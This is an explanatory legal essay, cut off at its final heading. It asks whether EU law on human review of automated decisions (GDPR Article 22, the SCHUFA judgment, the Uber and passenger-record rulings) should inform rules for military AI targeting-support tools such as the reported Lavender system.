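# Civilian law on human review of automated decisions as a model for military decision support

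## Targeting software, credit scores and the question of who decides

Armed forces use software to search intelligence for people and objects they might attack. When the software only recommends and a person formally decides, it is called a decision-support system, and each target it proposes is called a nomination. The value of the person's approval depends on what they do before giving it. European civilian law has faced the same problem. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy statute, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and regulators and courts apply this rule even when a person has given token approval. Lawyers and campaigners now disagree about whether the same reasoning should govern software that nominates people for lethal attack.

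Diplomats have debated autonomous weapons systems since 2014 under the Convention on Conventional Weapons. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) defines them as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor data, without a human operator's approval or review. Decision-support software that only nominates targets falls outside this definition because a human must approve each strike, but if that person approves nearly every nomination, the only practical difference is a delay of a few seconds.

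Armies want such software mainly because it produces targets quickly. In a 2021 book quoted in *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an Israeli intelligence commander complained of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. The Israeli military said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the Gaza war, or more than 400 a day, according to *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), an opinion piece hostile to the campaign. The United States has its own programme, Project Maven. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) disputes its advocates' claim that it made targeting more accurate or less harmful. At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move too fast for the people who are supposed to check it, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than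 humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

### A strike and a loan

In a simplified military chain, intelligence units collect intercepted calls, phone locations, aerial images and informants' reports. Software combines this material and scores each person for resemblance to known fighters, or flags a building as a likely weapons store. An analyst reviews the proposed target and some or all of the supporting material, then accepts or rejects the proposal. A commander weighs the target's value against the harm an attack would probably do to people nearby, and approves or refuses the strike. If the commander approves, a unit carries it out.

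The analyst and the commander have both signed off, but on different questions. The analyst is responsible for identifying the target. The commander may well take that identification as settled and ask whether an attack would be lawful and worthwhile. So a mistake in the score that gets past the analyst has a fair chance of getting past the commander too.

The chain behind a loan decision is shorter. A credit agency collects records of debts and missed payments and uses them to compute how likely a person is to repay. When the person applies for a loan, the bank buys the score, and a clerk sees that it is low and refuses. The clerk was formally free to lend, but the bank's policy or the clerk's own habits may have left nothing to decide. The agency (the scoring entity) can say that it only supplied a number, and the bank (the acting entity) can say that it only consulted one, so each can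 hold the other responsible. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself the decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The two chains work in similar ways but in very different circumstances. A refused applicant knows about the refusal, can ask for an explanation and can try another bank. A person whom software nominates for attack normally learns nothing beforehand, and correcting the record afterwards does little good. An army often both produces the score and acts on it. Its opponents also have strong reasons to hide and to corrupt the data, which few borrowers do with much skill. In war, errors in either direction can be deadly. A bank that wrongly refuses an applicant loses a customer, while an army that wrongly spares a fighter may lose soldiers or civilians of its own.

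### The rules on attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, governs the strike. The First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions sets out IHL's rules on attack more fully than any other treaty. Israel and the United States never ratified it, but both accept the core rules as customary law.

Under the basic rule of distinction, an attacker may target only fighters and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. In *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) use the standard wording for a military objective, which is an object whose nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action. The Protocol adds that destroying the object must offer a definite military advantage. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must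 presume that he or she is one. This presumption matters for scoring software because a score expresses how much doubt there is about a person. The treaty does not set a cut-off score, so somebody has to pick one, and lowering it from 90 to 80 is a choice about how many civilians will end up on the list. The quality of the inputs matters as much. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, which risked breaching the rule of distinction.

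Proportionality applies even when the attacker has identified the target correctly. It forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. There is no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, so the commander has to make a judgment before the attack. The IDF stressed in a 2024 reply to the Guardian that commanders assess proportionality on the information available to them before a strike, not on its results in hindsight. On this orthodox reading, a terrible outcome does not by itself prove a breach, and an investigator has to reconstruct what the commander knew, including what the software displayed.

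Precautions are the practical steps that give the other two rules effect. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, call off an attack on discovering a mistake, and warn civilians when circumstances permit. The duty to verify is IHL's closest equivalent to human review in civil law. Its weak point is the word "feasible". A check that an analyst can manage with ten nominations a day may not be feasible with four hundred, and an army under pressure can honestly say so, though its critics can reply that the army chose the pace. The Human Rights Watch release *Gaza* urges that no targeting decision rest "solely" on a machine learning tool's recommendations, which is very close to the language of Article 22. The Protocol has no clause about machine recommendations, so such a conclusion has to be derived from the general rules.

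Two tests determine who counts as a fighter. Targeting by status allows an attacker to strike members of the enemy's armed forces at any time, unless they have surrendered or are out of action through wounds or capture. Targeting by conduct applies to civilians, who lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. These tests are hard to apply to armed groups without uniforms or membership rolls. The IDF treats members of a group such as Hamas's military wing as lawful targets by status. The International Committee of the Red Cross would limit that category to people whose continuous function is combat, which excludes recruiters and financiers, but some governments define it more broadly.

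The choice between membership and direct participation as the test changes what a score would have to show. Membership lasts, and over months it leaves the sort of pattern in contacts and habits that software can detect. Direct participation depends on what someone is doing now. A high score for resemblance to known militants is at best evidence of membership. A commander can learn almost nothing from it about whether a civilian who once carried ammunition is now taking part in hostilities while at home.

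### The Lavender allegation and the Israeli reply

The best-known allegation of nominal approval comes from press reporting, and no court or public inquiry has established it. In April 2024 Abraham described a program called Lavender in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language sister outlet Local Call, relying on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had been directly involved in using AI to generate targets. Abraham reported that Lavender had at its peak marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to Meyer (2024), in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, the software learned the characteristics of known operatives from phone data, photographs and social connections, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100. The training data also included some civil defence workers. Meyer noted that Fortune could not verify the sources' accounts.

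According to those sources, in the first weeks of the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to examine the raw intelligence or why someone was listed. One officer said that human staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, enough to confirm that the target was male. Abraham also reported that the officers knew the system made errors in roughly 10 percent of cases.

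At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. The 10 percent figure most plausibly means that a tenth of the people the software marked were marked wrongly, since a tenth of all civilians, in a population of about two million, would be far more than 37,000 people. On that reading, the list at its peak would have held some 3,700 people who did not belong on it. It is unknown how many of them the army struck. Checking the target's sex would remove the women among them, but not a male civil defence worker whose phone habits resembled a militant's.

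The Israeli military rejects the account. It told the Guardian in 2024 that it uses no AI to identify terrorists or predict who might be one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. According to a longer description that the IDF published in June 2024 and last updated in October 2026, a tool directs an analyst to relevant information, and the analyst identifies a target. An authorised intelligence officer then approves the identification, and an operational commander decides on the strike after hearing from other professionals. The IDF also says that it assesses expected civilian harm separately for each strike, and that neither Lavender nor a second tool, Habsora ("the Gospel"), which suggests buildings and other objects, may be the sole basis for a target.

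The dispute revived in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor named after the army's shorthand for collateral damage. *Oscar-winning Israeli filmmakers' documentary on Gaza war premieres at Venice Film Festival* (Bahr, 2026) reports that the film presents 24 anonymous military insiders and builds on the earlier reporting. It has more witnesses than the 2024 reporting but does not independently corroborate it, because Abraham also did that reporting. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* (2026), the film's witnesses say the army set a number of civilian deaths it would accept for each potential strike. If commanders simply applied that number, their approval would be as mechanical as the analysts' approval is alleged to have been. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports the military's response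 that binding directives never granted automatic authorisation for a fixed number of civilians at risk. The military also said that AI "has never independently selected targets", and that most of the interviewees knew only the early, intelligence stages of a longer process.

Much of this denial is compatible with much of the allegation, because the IDF describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they and their colleagues did in particular weeks. A unit could spend 20 seconds on a target even if the army's rules demanded independent examination. The statement that AI never selected targets independently also doesn't answer the charge of rubber-stamping, which assumes that a human was involved. The two sides do contradict each other on whether Lavender rated people at all and whether officers had permission to adopt its output without examining the basis for it. The most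 useful missing figure is the override rate, the share of nominations that analysts rejected or changed. Neither the IDF's statements nor Abraham's report of the officers' testimony gives one.

The IDF and Human Rights Watch both hold that a machine's output must not be the only ground for an attack. They disagree about what a human must do for the decision to rest on more than that output. European regulators and courts have been answering the same question for loans and benefits.

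### Four answers

Data protection statutes often exclude defence, so nobody can simply apply the GDPR to an air strike. Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) points out this exclusion and urges states to write data protection safeguards into any new rules on such weapons. The debate is therefore about whether military rules should borrow the reasoning behind data protection law, and it has produced four positions.

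- **The reasoning transfers.** A sign-off that could not have changed the result is no decision, whether the result is a refused loan or a bombed house.
- **The law of war needs its own test.** IHL already asks what a commander reasonably judged on the information available and what precautions were feasible, and a standard built for credit applicants would fit that inquiry badly.
- **Borrow administrative duties instead of the individual right.** Since a targeted person can rarely contest anything in time, the law should put obligations on the institution, such as audit trails and recorded reasons.
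- **Human review is the wrong safeguard to copy.** People tend to defer to machine recommendations even when their job is to question them, so protection has to come from testing the software and limiting its use.

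## Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment step by step

### The text of the article

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea behind Article 22 to a French law of January 1978, which barred courts from assessing a person's behaviour by automated processing alone. A 1995 EU directive made this a general right, and the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, kept it.

In Article 22, the data subject is the person the data are about, and the controller is the body that decides why and how to process them. Profiling is any automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict how they will work, spend or move about.

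Paragraph 1 gives the data subject a right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" that person. Profiling counts as automated processing here. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect. Recital 71 in the GDPR's preamble gives two examples of similarly significant effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention.

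Paragraph 2 lists three exceptions. A controller may leave the decision to a machine if:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the data subject and a controller;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards; or
- the data subject has explicitly consented.

Under paragraph 3, a controller that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. The paragraph does not mention decisions authorised by law, but in the SCHUFA judgment the Court of Justice read the same three rights into the safeguards that an authorising law must contain. That reading would matter if a legislature copied Article 22 into military law. People whom an army may attack have not contracted with it or consented to being targeted, so only the exception for decisions authorised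 by law could apply.

Paragraph 4 limits the use of sensitive data, such as data on ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership and health. Even an otherwise permitted automated decision may use such data only if the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Both cases require suitable safeguards.

Article 22 therefore does not apply if a person really takes part before the decision is made. If the decision is automated under the contract or consent exception, a person must be available afterwards to review the case.

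### A refused loan and a trade secret

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 on 7 December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen*. The case arose from a loan refusal in Germany. SCHUFA is a private company that sells lenders information about consumers' creditworthiness. To score a person, it assigns them to a group with comparable characteristics and assumes that they will behave as members of the group have behaved.

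A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score, which Nathan Genicot gives as 85.96 percent in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), and outlined its method. It would not say which factors it used or how it weighted them, because it considered them a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

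OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The judges suspected a gap in the law. In their view, the score normally determined whether and on what terms a lender would deal with someone, yet SCHUFA could deny having made any decision. In October 2021 they asked the CJEU whether producing a score is itself a solely automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

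At this point SCHUFA argued that the case should stop because it had told OQ enough and had already erased the score, so an answer could make no difference. The CJEU replied that it presumes a national court's questions to be relevant, and answered them. In this procedure the CJEU interprets EU law, while the national court establishes the facts and decides the case. The CJEU therefore relied on the Wiesbaden court's account of how lenders behave rather than hearing evidence itself.

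### Three conditions

Article 22(1) applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects (paragraph 43 of the judgment).

The GDPR does not define "decision". The CJEU noted that Article 22 covers acts that significantly affect a person as well as acts with legal effects, and that under recital 71 a decision "may include a measure". It concluded that the concept is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness as a probability (paragraphs 44 to 46). A score can therefore be a decision, but whether a particular score is one depends on how it is then used.

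The CJEU addressed "solely automated" in a single paragraph (47). It treated the condition as met because everyone agreed that SCHUFA engaged in profiling and the question from Wiesbaden described the "automated establishment" of a probability value. This reasoning is rather quick, since the GDPR defines profiling as "any form of automated processing" that evaluates a person, which could cover a process in which a human also takes part. But nobody claimed that SCHUFA's staff worked out scores by judgment. Once the score itself counts as the decision, the lender's clerk is irrelevant to whether the decision was solely automated, because the clerk plays no part in computing the score.

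In assessing the score's effects, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" where the score is insufficient (paragraph 48). Such a score has at least a significant effect on the applicant. Where it plays a "determining role" in the granting of credit, producing it is itself a decision under Article 22(1) (paragraph 50).

Genicot points out that the CJEU seems to have swapped two of the conditions. Refusing credit clearly has serious effects, so one would expect the finding about "almost all cases" to help show that the score is a decision, but the CJEU used it to show the effects. The swap made no difference to OQ, but it can obscure how much the ruling depends on one finding of fact by a lower court. Without that finding, SCHUFA's score would be a number that a lender might or might not rely on.

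The Wiesbaden court found only that low scores led to refusals, and the CJEU did not ask whether high scores led to loans. A score that works purely as a veto can therefore count as a decision, even if the lender carefully weighs every other application.

### Circumvention and the missing explanation

The CJEU then tested its reading against the purpose of Article 22. It held that the article lays down a "prohibition in principle", despite the word "right" in the wording of paragraph 1, and that a controller can infringe it without any complaint from the person affected (paragraph 52). Rijo notes that European data protection authorities had taken the same view in their 2017 guidelines. This holding may be the most useful part of the judgment for targeting, because a prohibition binds the institution even if the people on its target list never learn of it.

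The Court next argued that a narrower reading would allow circumvention (paragraphs 61 and 62). If scoring were only a preparatory step and the lender's refusal were the only decision, SCHUFA's work would escape every requirement of Article 22, although it almost entirely determined the outcome. Any company could avoid the rule by buying its scores from another company and having its own staff issue the refusals.

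The CJEU also pointed to a gap in information (paragraph 63). Article 15 of the GDPR entitles a person who faces an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If SCHUFA had decided nothing, it would not owe OQ this information. The lender might owe it, but could not supply it, because lenders generally do not know how SCHUFA computes its scores. By treating the score as the decision, the CJEU placed the duty on the company that could actually explain it. (How much it must explain was the subject of a later case, Dun & Bradstreet, in 2025.)

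These two arguments assume that one body scores and another acts. They would fit a coalition in which one state's software nominates targets for another state's aircraft. They have less force against an army that does both jobs, since it holds all the information and could not attribute the decision to someone else.

Under the judgment, SCHUFA's scoring is unlawful wherever lenders draw strongly on it, unless one of the three exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court thought that only Paragraph 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act could serve as an authorising law, but doubted even that, because the provision regulates the use of scores and not their production. The CJEU left the point to the Wiesbaden court, but added that if Paragraph 31 proved incompatible with EU law, SCHUFA would be acting without any legal basis and breaching the prohibition.

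### A clerk the court never examined

In SCHUFA, the CJEU held that the relevant decision was SCHUFA's automated scoring of OQ, not the lender's later handling of her application. The court therefore did not need to ask, and did not ask, how long the lender's clerk spent on her file, what else was in it, or whether the clerk had the authority to lend to her anyway. Although it is easy to mistake for a ruling on rubber-stamping, the judgment does not decide that issue.

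The token-involvement rule, which comes from regulators' guidance and national cases, covers rubber-stamping. Under this rule, a person who routinely approves a machine's output does not count as human involvement. SCHUFA created a different rule, the score-as-decision rule. Both rules often apply to the same loan, but one can apply without the other.

| Situation | Token-involvement rule | Score-as-decision rule |
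|---|---|---|
| A bank's own software scores applicants, and a clerk approves every result unread | Applies to the bank | Adds nothing, since the bank does both jobs |
| An agency supplies the score, and the clerk refuses everyone below a cut-off | Applies to the bank | Applies to the agency |
| An agency supplies the score, and the clerk studies each file but still refuses nearly every low scorer | Does not apply | Arguably applies to the agency |
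| An agency's score is a minor input to the bank's software, and the clerk approves the software's results unread | Applies to the bank | Does not apply to the agency |

The third row shows why the difference matters. A bank can satisfy the token-involvement rule by giving its clerks more time, better information and real authority to disagree. That reform may not change the agency's legal position, because if careful clerks still refuse almost every applicant with a low score, the finding that decided SCHUFA still holds.

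The reports about Lavender raise both issues. The allegation of 20-second checks concerns token involvement, and the Israeli military's reply about independent examination addresses only that complaint. A complaint based on SCHUFA would concern how often a high score ended in approval, regardless of how long the analyst took. Testing it would require the override rate, which has not been published.

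### What the judgment left open

The CJEU did not say how much a bank must rely on a score to draw "strongly" on it. If a bank refuses 980 of 1,000 applicants with low scores, that is surely "almost all cases". If it refuses 700, because clerks found a good reason to lend to the other 300, the judgment contains no threshold to compare with 70 percent. The refusal rate alone also cannot distinguish deference from agreement, because clerks who investigated every file and found that low scorers really were poor risks might also refuse 980. One could argue that such a bank relies on its own enquiries and does not draw strongly on the score, or that the score still predicts the outcome and so plays the determining role. The judgment supports either reading, and a military lawyer defending a low override rate would certainly choose the first.

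It is also unclear who must provide the human intervention. Article 22(3) places the duty on the controller, and if the score is the decision, the controller is presumably SCHUFA. A SCHUFA employee could correct a wrong entry and recalculate the score but could not grant the loan, while the lender's clerk could grant it but could not see how the formula works. The CJEU did not settle whether the lender's refusal is a second automated decision with its own safeguards. It only assumed this for the sake of argument when explaining why the lender could not supply the missing information.

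Genicot's post on Verfassungsblog raises a problem of timing. The same score may be a decision when one bank treats it as conclusive and only evidence when another bank weighs it alongside other things. Employers and insurers use credit scores too. An agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it cannot know how its customers will use the score. Genicot suggests treating credit scores as decisions in every case, and points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose a consumer's score and the main factors that lowered it, however the score is used. This rule would be simpler to apply, but it would give up the idea that a score becomes a decision because of its influence on somebody.

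OQ's case went back to the Wiesbaden court, which had to decide whether Paragraph 31 authorises scoring and, if so, whether it contains the safeguards that Article 22 requires. The CJEU's interpretation of Article 22 stands regardless of how that court read the German statute.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

The text that the CJEU interpreted may change. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other EU data laws. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a later draft dated 22 June, marks up the Commission's wording. The Commission's proposal would replace the "right not to be subject" to an automated decision with a rule that a decision may rest solely on automated processing "only where" an exception applies. It would also extend the contract exception to any decision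 necessary for the contract, even if a human could have taken it.

EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Logically, the new opening sentence changes little, since "may only where" rules out the same decisions as "may not unless". The change to the contract exception is more serious. Currently, an applicant can argue that a bank with competent clerks does not need to automate its refusals. The amendment would end that argument, although the bank would still have to provide human intervention on request.

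The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, has changed its position on the proposal at least once. It circulated its first compromise, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), on 20 February, and in March EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) welcomed the removal of the change to Article 22. A milder amendment came back in April. According to the Council's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the new version kept both the prohibition and the right, and put the clarification about contracts in recital 38. The June draft also keeps the right, and its recital explains that a controller may automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a human could take it. The Council had therefore rejected the Commission's wording but accepted much of the substance. Recitals do not bind as articles do, but they influence judges, and the CJEU relied on recital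 71 throughout SCHUFA.

The member states' ambassadors agreed their negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The June draft is good evidence of what the mandate provides on Article 22, but not proof, because the text was revised further in between. Rijo (*EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026) mentions late changes on trade secrets and the burden for small companies. White (*EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*) goes through the mandate's main GDPR amendments without mentioning automated decisions.

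In late October, the European Parliament had not adopted a position on any part of the package, including Article 22. Its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and negotiations cannot begin until Parliament adopts a position. EU leaders had asked in March for agreement by the end of 2026, which now looks unlikely. Britain has already loosened its rules more than either EU draft would. Since February 2026, its version of the GDPR has generally allowed significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards, and has kept the stricter rules only for sensitive data.

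Neither the Commission's wording nor the Council's June draft redefines "decision" or removes "solely". If either became law, a controller would find it easier to justify automating a decision necessary for a contract, but the rules on treating scores as decisions and on token human involvement would both still apply.

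## When human review counts as meaningful in civil practice

European regulators wrote down the token-involvement rule before the GDPR took effect. Until 2018, the EU's national data protection authorities worked together in the Article 29 Working Party. It adopted guidelines on automated decisions, usually cited as WP251, in October 2017 and revised them in February 2018. The European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party, has endorsed them, as Mike notes in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (2026). Courts have used the test in the guidelines, although they are not bound by it.

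Under WP251, a controller cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement", for instance by having someone routinely apply automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all relevant data.

The guidelines also describe a process that falls outside Article 22, in which a person reviews a software recommendation and considers other factors before deciding. Whether the review is meaningful depends largely on those other factors. A clerk who sees only a score of 40 and a cut-off of 50 may have full authority to lend but has no reason to approve the loan.

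Under WP251, controllers should record how much human involvement there is, and at what stage, in their data protection impact assessment, the written risk analysis that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing. *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) makes such records central. It proposes treating human intervention less as a right for individuals to invoke and more as a duty through which an organisation shows that it controls its own decisions. On that view, an organisation must have evidence about its reviewers, and the best-known case on token review was decided on the lack of such evidence.

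### Uber's risk team in Kraków

Several drivers went to court in Amsterdam after Uber's software flagged them for possible fraud and they lost their accounts. According to *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, a summary by the law firm De Clercq, Uber told the district court in 2021 that a specialised team investigated each signal, using internal protocols and its own experience, and could deactivate an account only if two employees agreed. The court accepted this as meaningful human intervention without testing whether Uber's staff followed the procedure. It did so because the drivers had not disputed Uber's description, and Dutch civil courts treat undisputed statements as proven, as EU Law Analysis (2021) explains.

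On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal came to the opposite conclusion. Uber said that one or more members of its risk team in Kraków had investigated every case by hand. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court found that Uber had not shown this to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". Nobody had spoken to the drivers. The court also had no example of the team contacting a driver after a temporary block and deciding on the basis of that conversation, and no figure for how often this happened. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, three of the four drivers had received messages that did not specify what they had done wrong, and Uber told all four that the decision was final.

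A written rule that two people must agree does not prove that they reviewed a case meaningfully. The appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that its Kraków team did so, but did not establish that the team had approved cases without scrutiny. This decided the case because Uber bore the burden of proof. An army that answered a similar claim by citing its directives would be in the same position as Uber on appeal.

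On the same day, the court ruled on a case involving Ola, a rival ride-hailing firm, that partly concerned a "fraud probability score" Ola calculated for its drivers. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) lists fraud scoring, ride assignment, pricing and driver ratings among the processes that the court treated as automated decisions. The ruling is less informative about what a reviewer must do, but it shows that the court treated a score as a decision eight months before SCHUFA.

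The court required both companies to explain their systems to drivers and did not accept trade secrecy as a reason to withhold everything. But it limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises that limit because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human finally makes. Under the limit, if Uber had shown that its team reviewed cases properly, the drivers would have had a weaker claim to learn how the software had singled them out.

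### Decisions nobody reviewed

Regulators have an easier task when no one reviewed the decision. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator that had passed on the original complaint. The finding covers temporary blocks for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent blocks for low customer ratings. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and said it would appeal, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

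datenschutz notizen describes two similar decisions from September 2025. An Austrian consumer applied online to an energy supplier, which confirmed the application and then rejected it within about a minute, relying on a score from the credit agency KSV1870. Austria's data protection authority reconstructed the process and found that no human had been involved. It treated the agency's score and the supplier's rejection as two automated decisions. The supplier could rely on the exception for contracts, but KSV1870 had no contract with the consumer, and the authority banned it from scoring that person for automated decisions without consent. In Hamburg, the regulator fined a financial company €492,000 for rejecting credit card applications automatically and then answering applicants' questions with boilerplate.

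Neither company could have defended itself by pointing to a reviewer. The Austrian decision does suggest an answer to a question the CJEU left open in SCHUFA: whether a refusal by the body acting on the score can itself be an automated decision, as well as the score.

### Professors, couriers and bank staff

A Portuguese university planned to use software that would watch students through their webcams during exams, analyse biometric patterns and score each student for the likelihood of cheating. Professors would decide whether to investigate, so the university argued that there was no automated decision. In May 2021 the Portuguese data protection authority rejected this argument. Mike reports that the authority objected that the professors had no guidelines for interpreting the scores and no criteria for their own decisions, which could lead them to routinely accept the system's output.

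The professors clearly had authority, and presumably they could recognise cheating. But nobody had told them what a high score meant or when they should disregard one. The authority reached its view before the university had used the software, so it had no override rate to examine and judged the review by its design. A regulator or a military lawyer could do the same before a system goes live.

Support for the Portuguese reasoning comes from national decisions. Mike holds that the CJEU later confirmed that reasoning in SCHUFA, but this overstates the judgment, because the court never examined what the lender's clerk did.

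In one Italian case, the food delivery company Foodinho argued that its system for managing couriers was not solely automated because employees had set its parameters by hand. The Italian authority rejected this argument in June 2021 because, once in operation, the algorithm applied those parameters without human input in individual cases. By the same logic, a commander who picks the cut-off score for a target list has set a parameter but has not yet reviewed anyone on it.

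The main examples of sufficient review come from Spain. In January 2021 the Spanish authority found that the bank Caixabank fell outside Article 22, although it profiled its customers extensively, because its employees used the profiles but exercised independent judgment on each credit and pricing decision. (The authority still fined the bank €6 million for poor information and invalid consent.) In 2022 it reached the same conclusion about the dating app Grindr, whose staff analysed automated signals before deciding whether to remove content or block an account.

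Mike has doubts about the Grindr reasoning because staff on a platform that moderates millions of items a day may not be able to do more than confirm what the software has flagged. Like the Portuguese authority, Mike would ask whether reviewers have guidelines, criteria of their own and a real opportunity to deviate. The Caixabank finding seems stronger because a loan officer normally knows things about a customer that are not in the profile.

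The legal scholar Claudio Sarra, whom Mike cites with approval, proposes a stricter test. A decision would count as solely automated unless the controller can prove that a human intervened in that particular case in a way that would have altered the outcome. General monitoring of the system would not be enough. Read literally, this test would fail a reviewer who studied a file for an hour and then accepted the machine's result. A more sensible test, and one closer to WP251, is whether the reviewer's work could have changed the result.

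### Jobseekers in three groups

Austria's public employment service developed an algorithm, AMAS, to predict how likely jobseekers were to find work. It used age, gender, education, caring duties, health and other factors to sort people into three groups. Counsellors made the final decisions. They were to concentrate intensive help on the middle group and give less help to people with the poorest prospects.

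The Austrian data protection authority found the processing unlawful in 2020, fearing that counsellors would routinely adopt the results. The Federal Administrative Court overturned this decision because it considered the statute on the employment service's public tasks a sufficient basis for the processing. In December 2023, shortly after SCHUFA, the Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside and sent the case back for the lower court to establish how far the counsellors' decisions depended on the computed result.

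Judging whether the counsellors' review is meaningful requires finding out what happens in their interviews, which is hard to do before the system is in full use. Neither the employment service's point that a counsellor formally decides nor the data protection authority's prediction that counsellors would defer to the system could settle the question.

### Screening airline passengers

The closest civil parallel to a target list is the EU's system for screening air passengers. Under a 2016 directive on passenger name records, airlines send booking data, including names, itineraries, payment details and baggage, to a special unit in each member state. The unit's software checks every passenger against police databases and against criteria meant to pick out people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Staff review the matches and pass some of them to the police or other authorities,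 which may then question, search or arrest the passenger.

The human rights group Ligue des droits humains challenged Belgium's law implementing the directive. The Belgian Constitutional Court referred the case to the CJEU, which ruled on 21 June 2022 (*Ligue des droits humains*, C-817/19). The CJEU upheld the directive, but only by reading it narrowly, and much of that reading concerns the people who check the matches.

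The directive requires staff to review every positive match individually, by non-automated means, before they pass it on. According to figures before the CJEU, reviewers in 2018 and 2019 found that the software had wrongly matched at least five out of every six people it identified. The dispute about Lavender lacks an override rate like this one, which shows both that reviewers in a security service can reject most of what a machine gives them and that the matches were poor. The figure doesn't measure how many of the remaining passengers really were criminals, since it counts only the errors that reviewers caught.

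Because so many matches were wrong, the CJEU held that an instruction to review them was not enough. Each unit must have clear and precise rules to guide its staff, including objective criteria for two questions:

- whether the match really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime; and
- whether the automated processing was free of discrimination.

The CJEU wanted these rules partly so that different reviewers would treat similar passengers alike. If the review produces no reasonable suspicion, the unit must not pass the match on. Staff must document what they did so that supervisors can check whether it was lawful. The authorities that receive a match may not make an adverse decision based solely on automated processing. Where the software and the human reviewer disagree, the reviewer's result should take precedence.

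The judgment also restricts the software. The directive refers to "pre-determined" criteria, and the CJEU concluded that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weighting without human intervention or review. The court also objected that such systems are opaque, so it may be impossible to understand why a program flagged a particular passenger. Individual review would then be pointless, and the passenger might have no effective way to challenge the result in court.

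The CJEU's objection to machine learning can be read narrowly or widely. On the narrow reading, which the wording favours, it covers only systems that keep modifying themselves while in use. A model that engineers train once, freeze and submit for approval would then be acceptable, because people have reviewed the version that runs. But a frozen model can be just as opaque as one that keeps learning, leaving a reviewer equally unable to tell why it flagged someone, which supports a wider reading. The difference would matter for a program like the one Abraham described, which reportedly learned from the characteristics of known militants.

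The ruling interprets one directive on policing and does not govern armed forces. But it answers the objection that such review belongs only in banks and job centres, because the CJEU imposed it on services looking for terrorists. In some respects the court asked for more than WP251, which does not mention written criteria for reviewers or the software's capacity to change.

### What regulators now ask for

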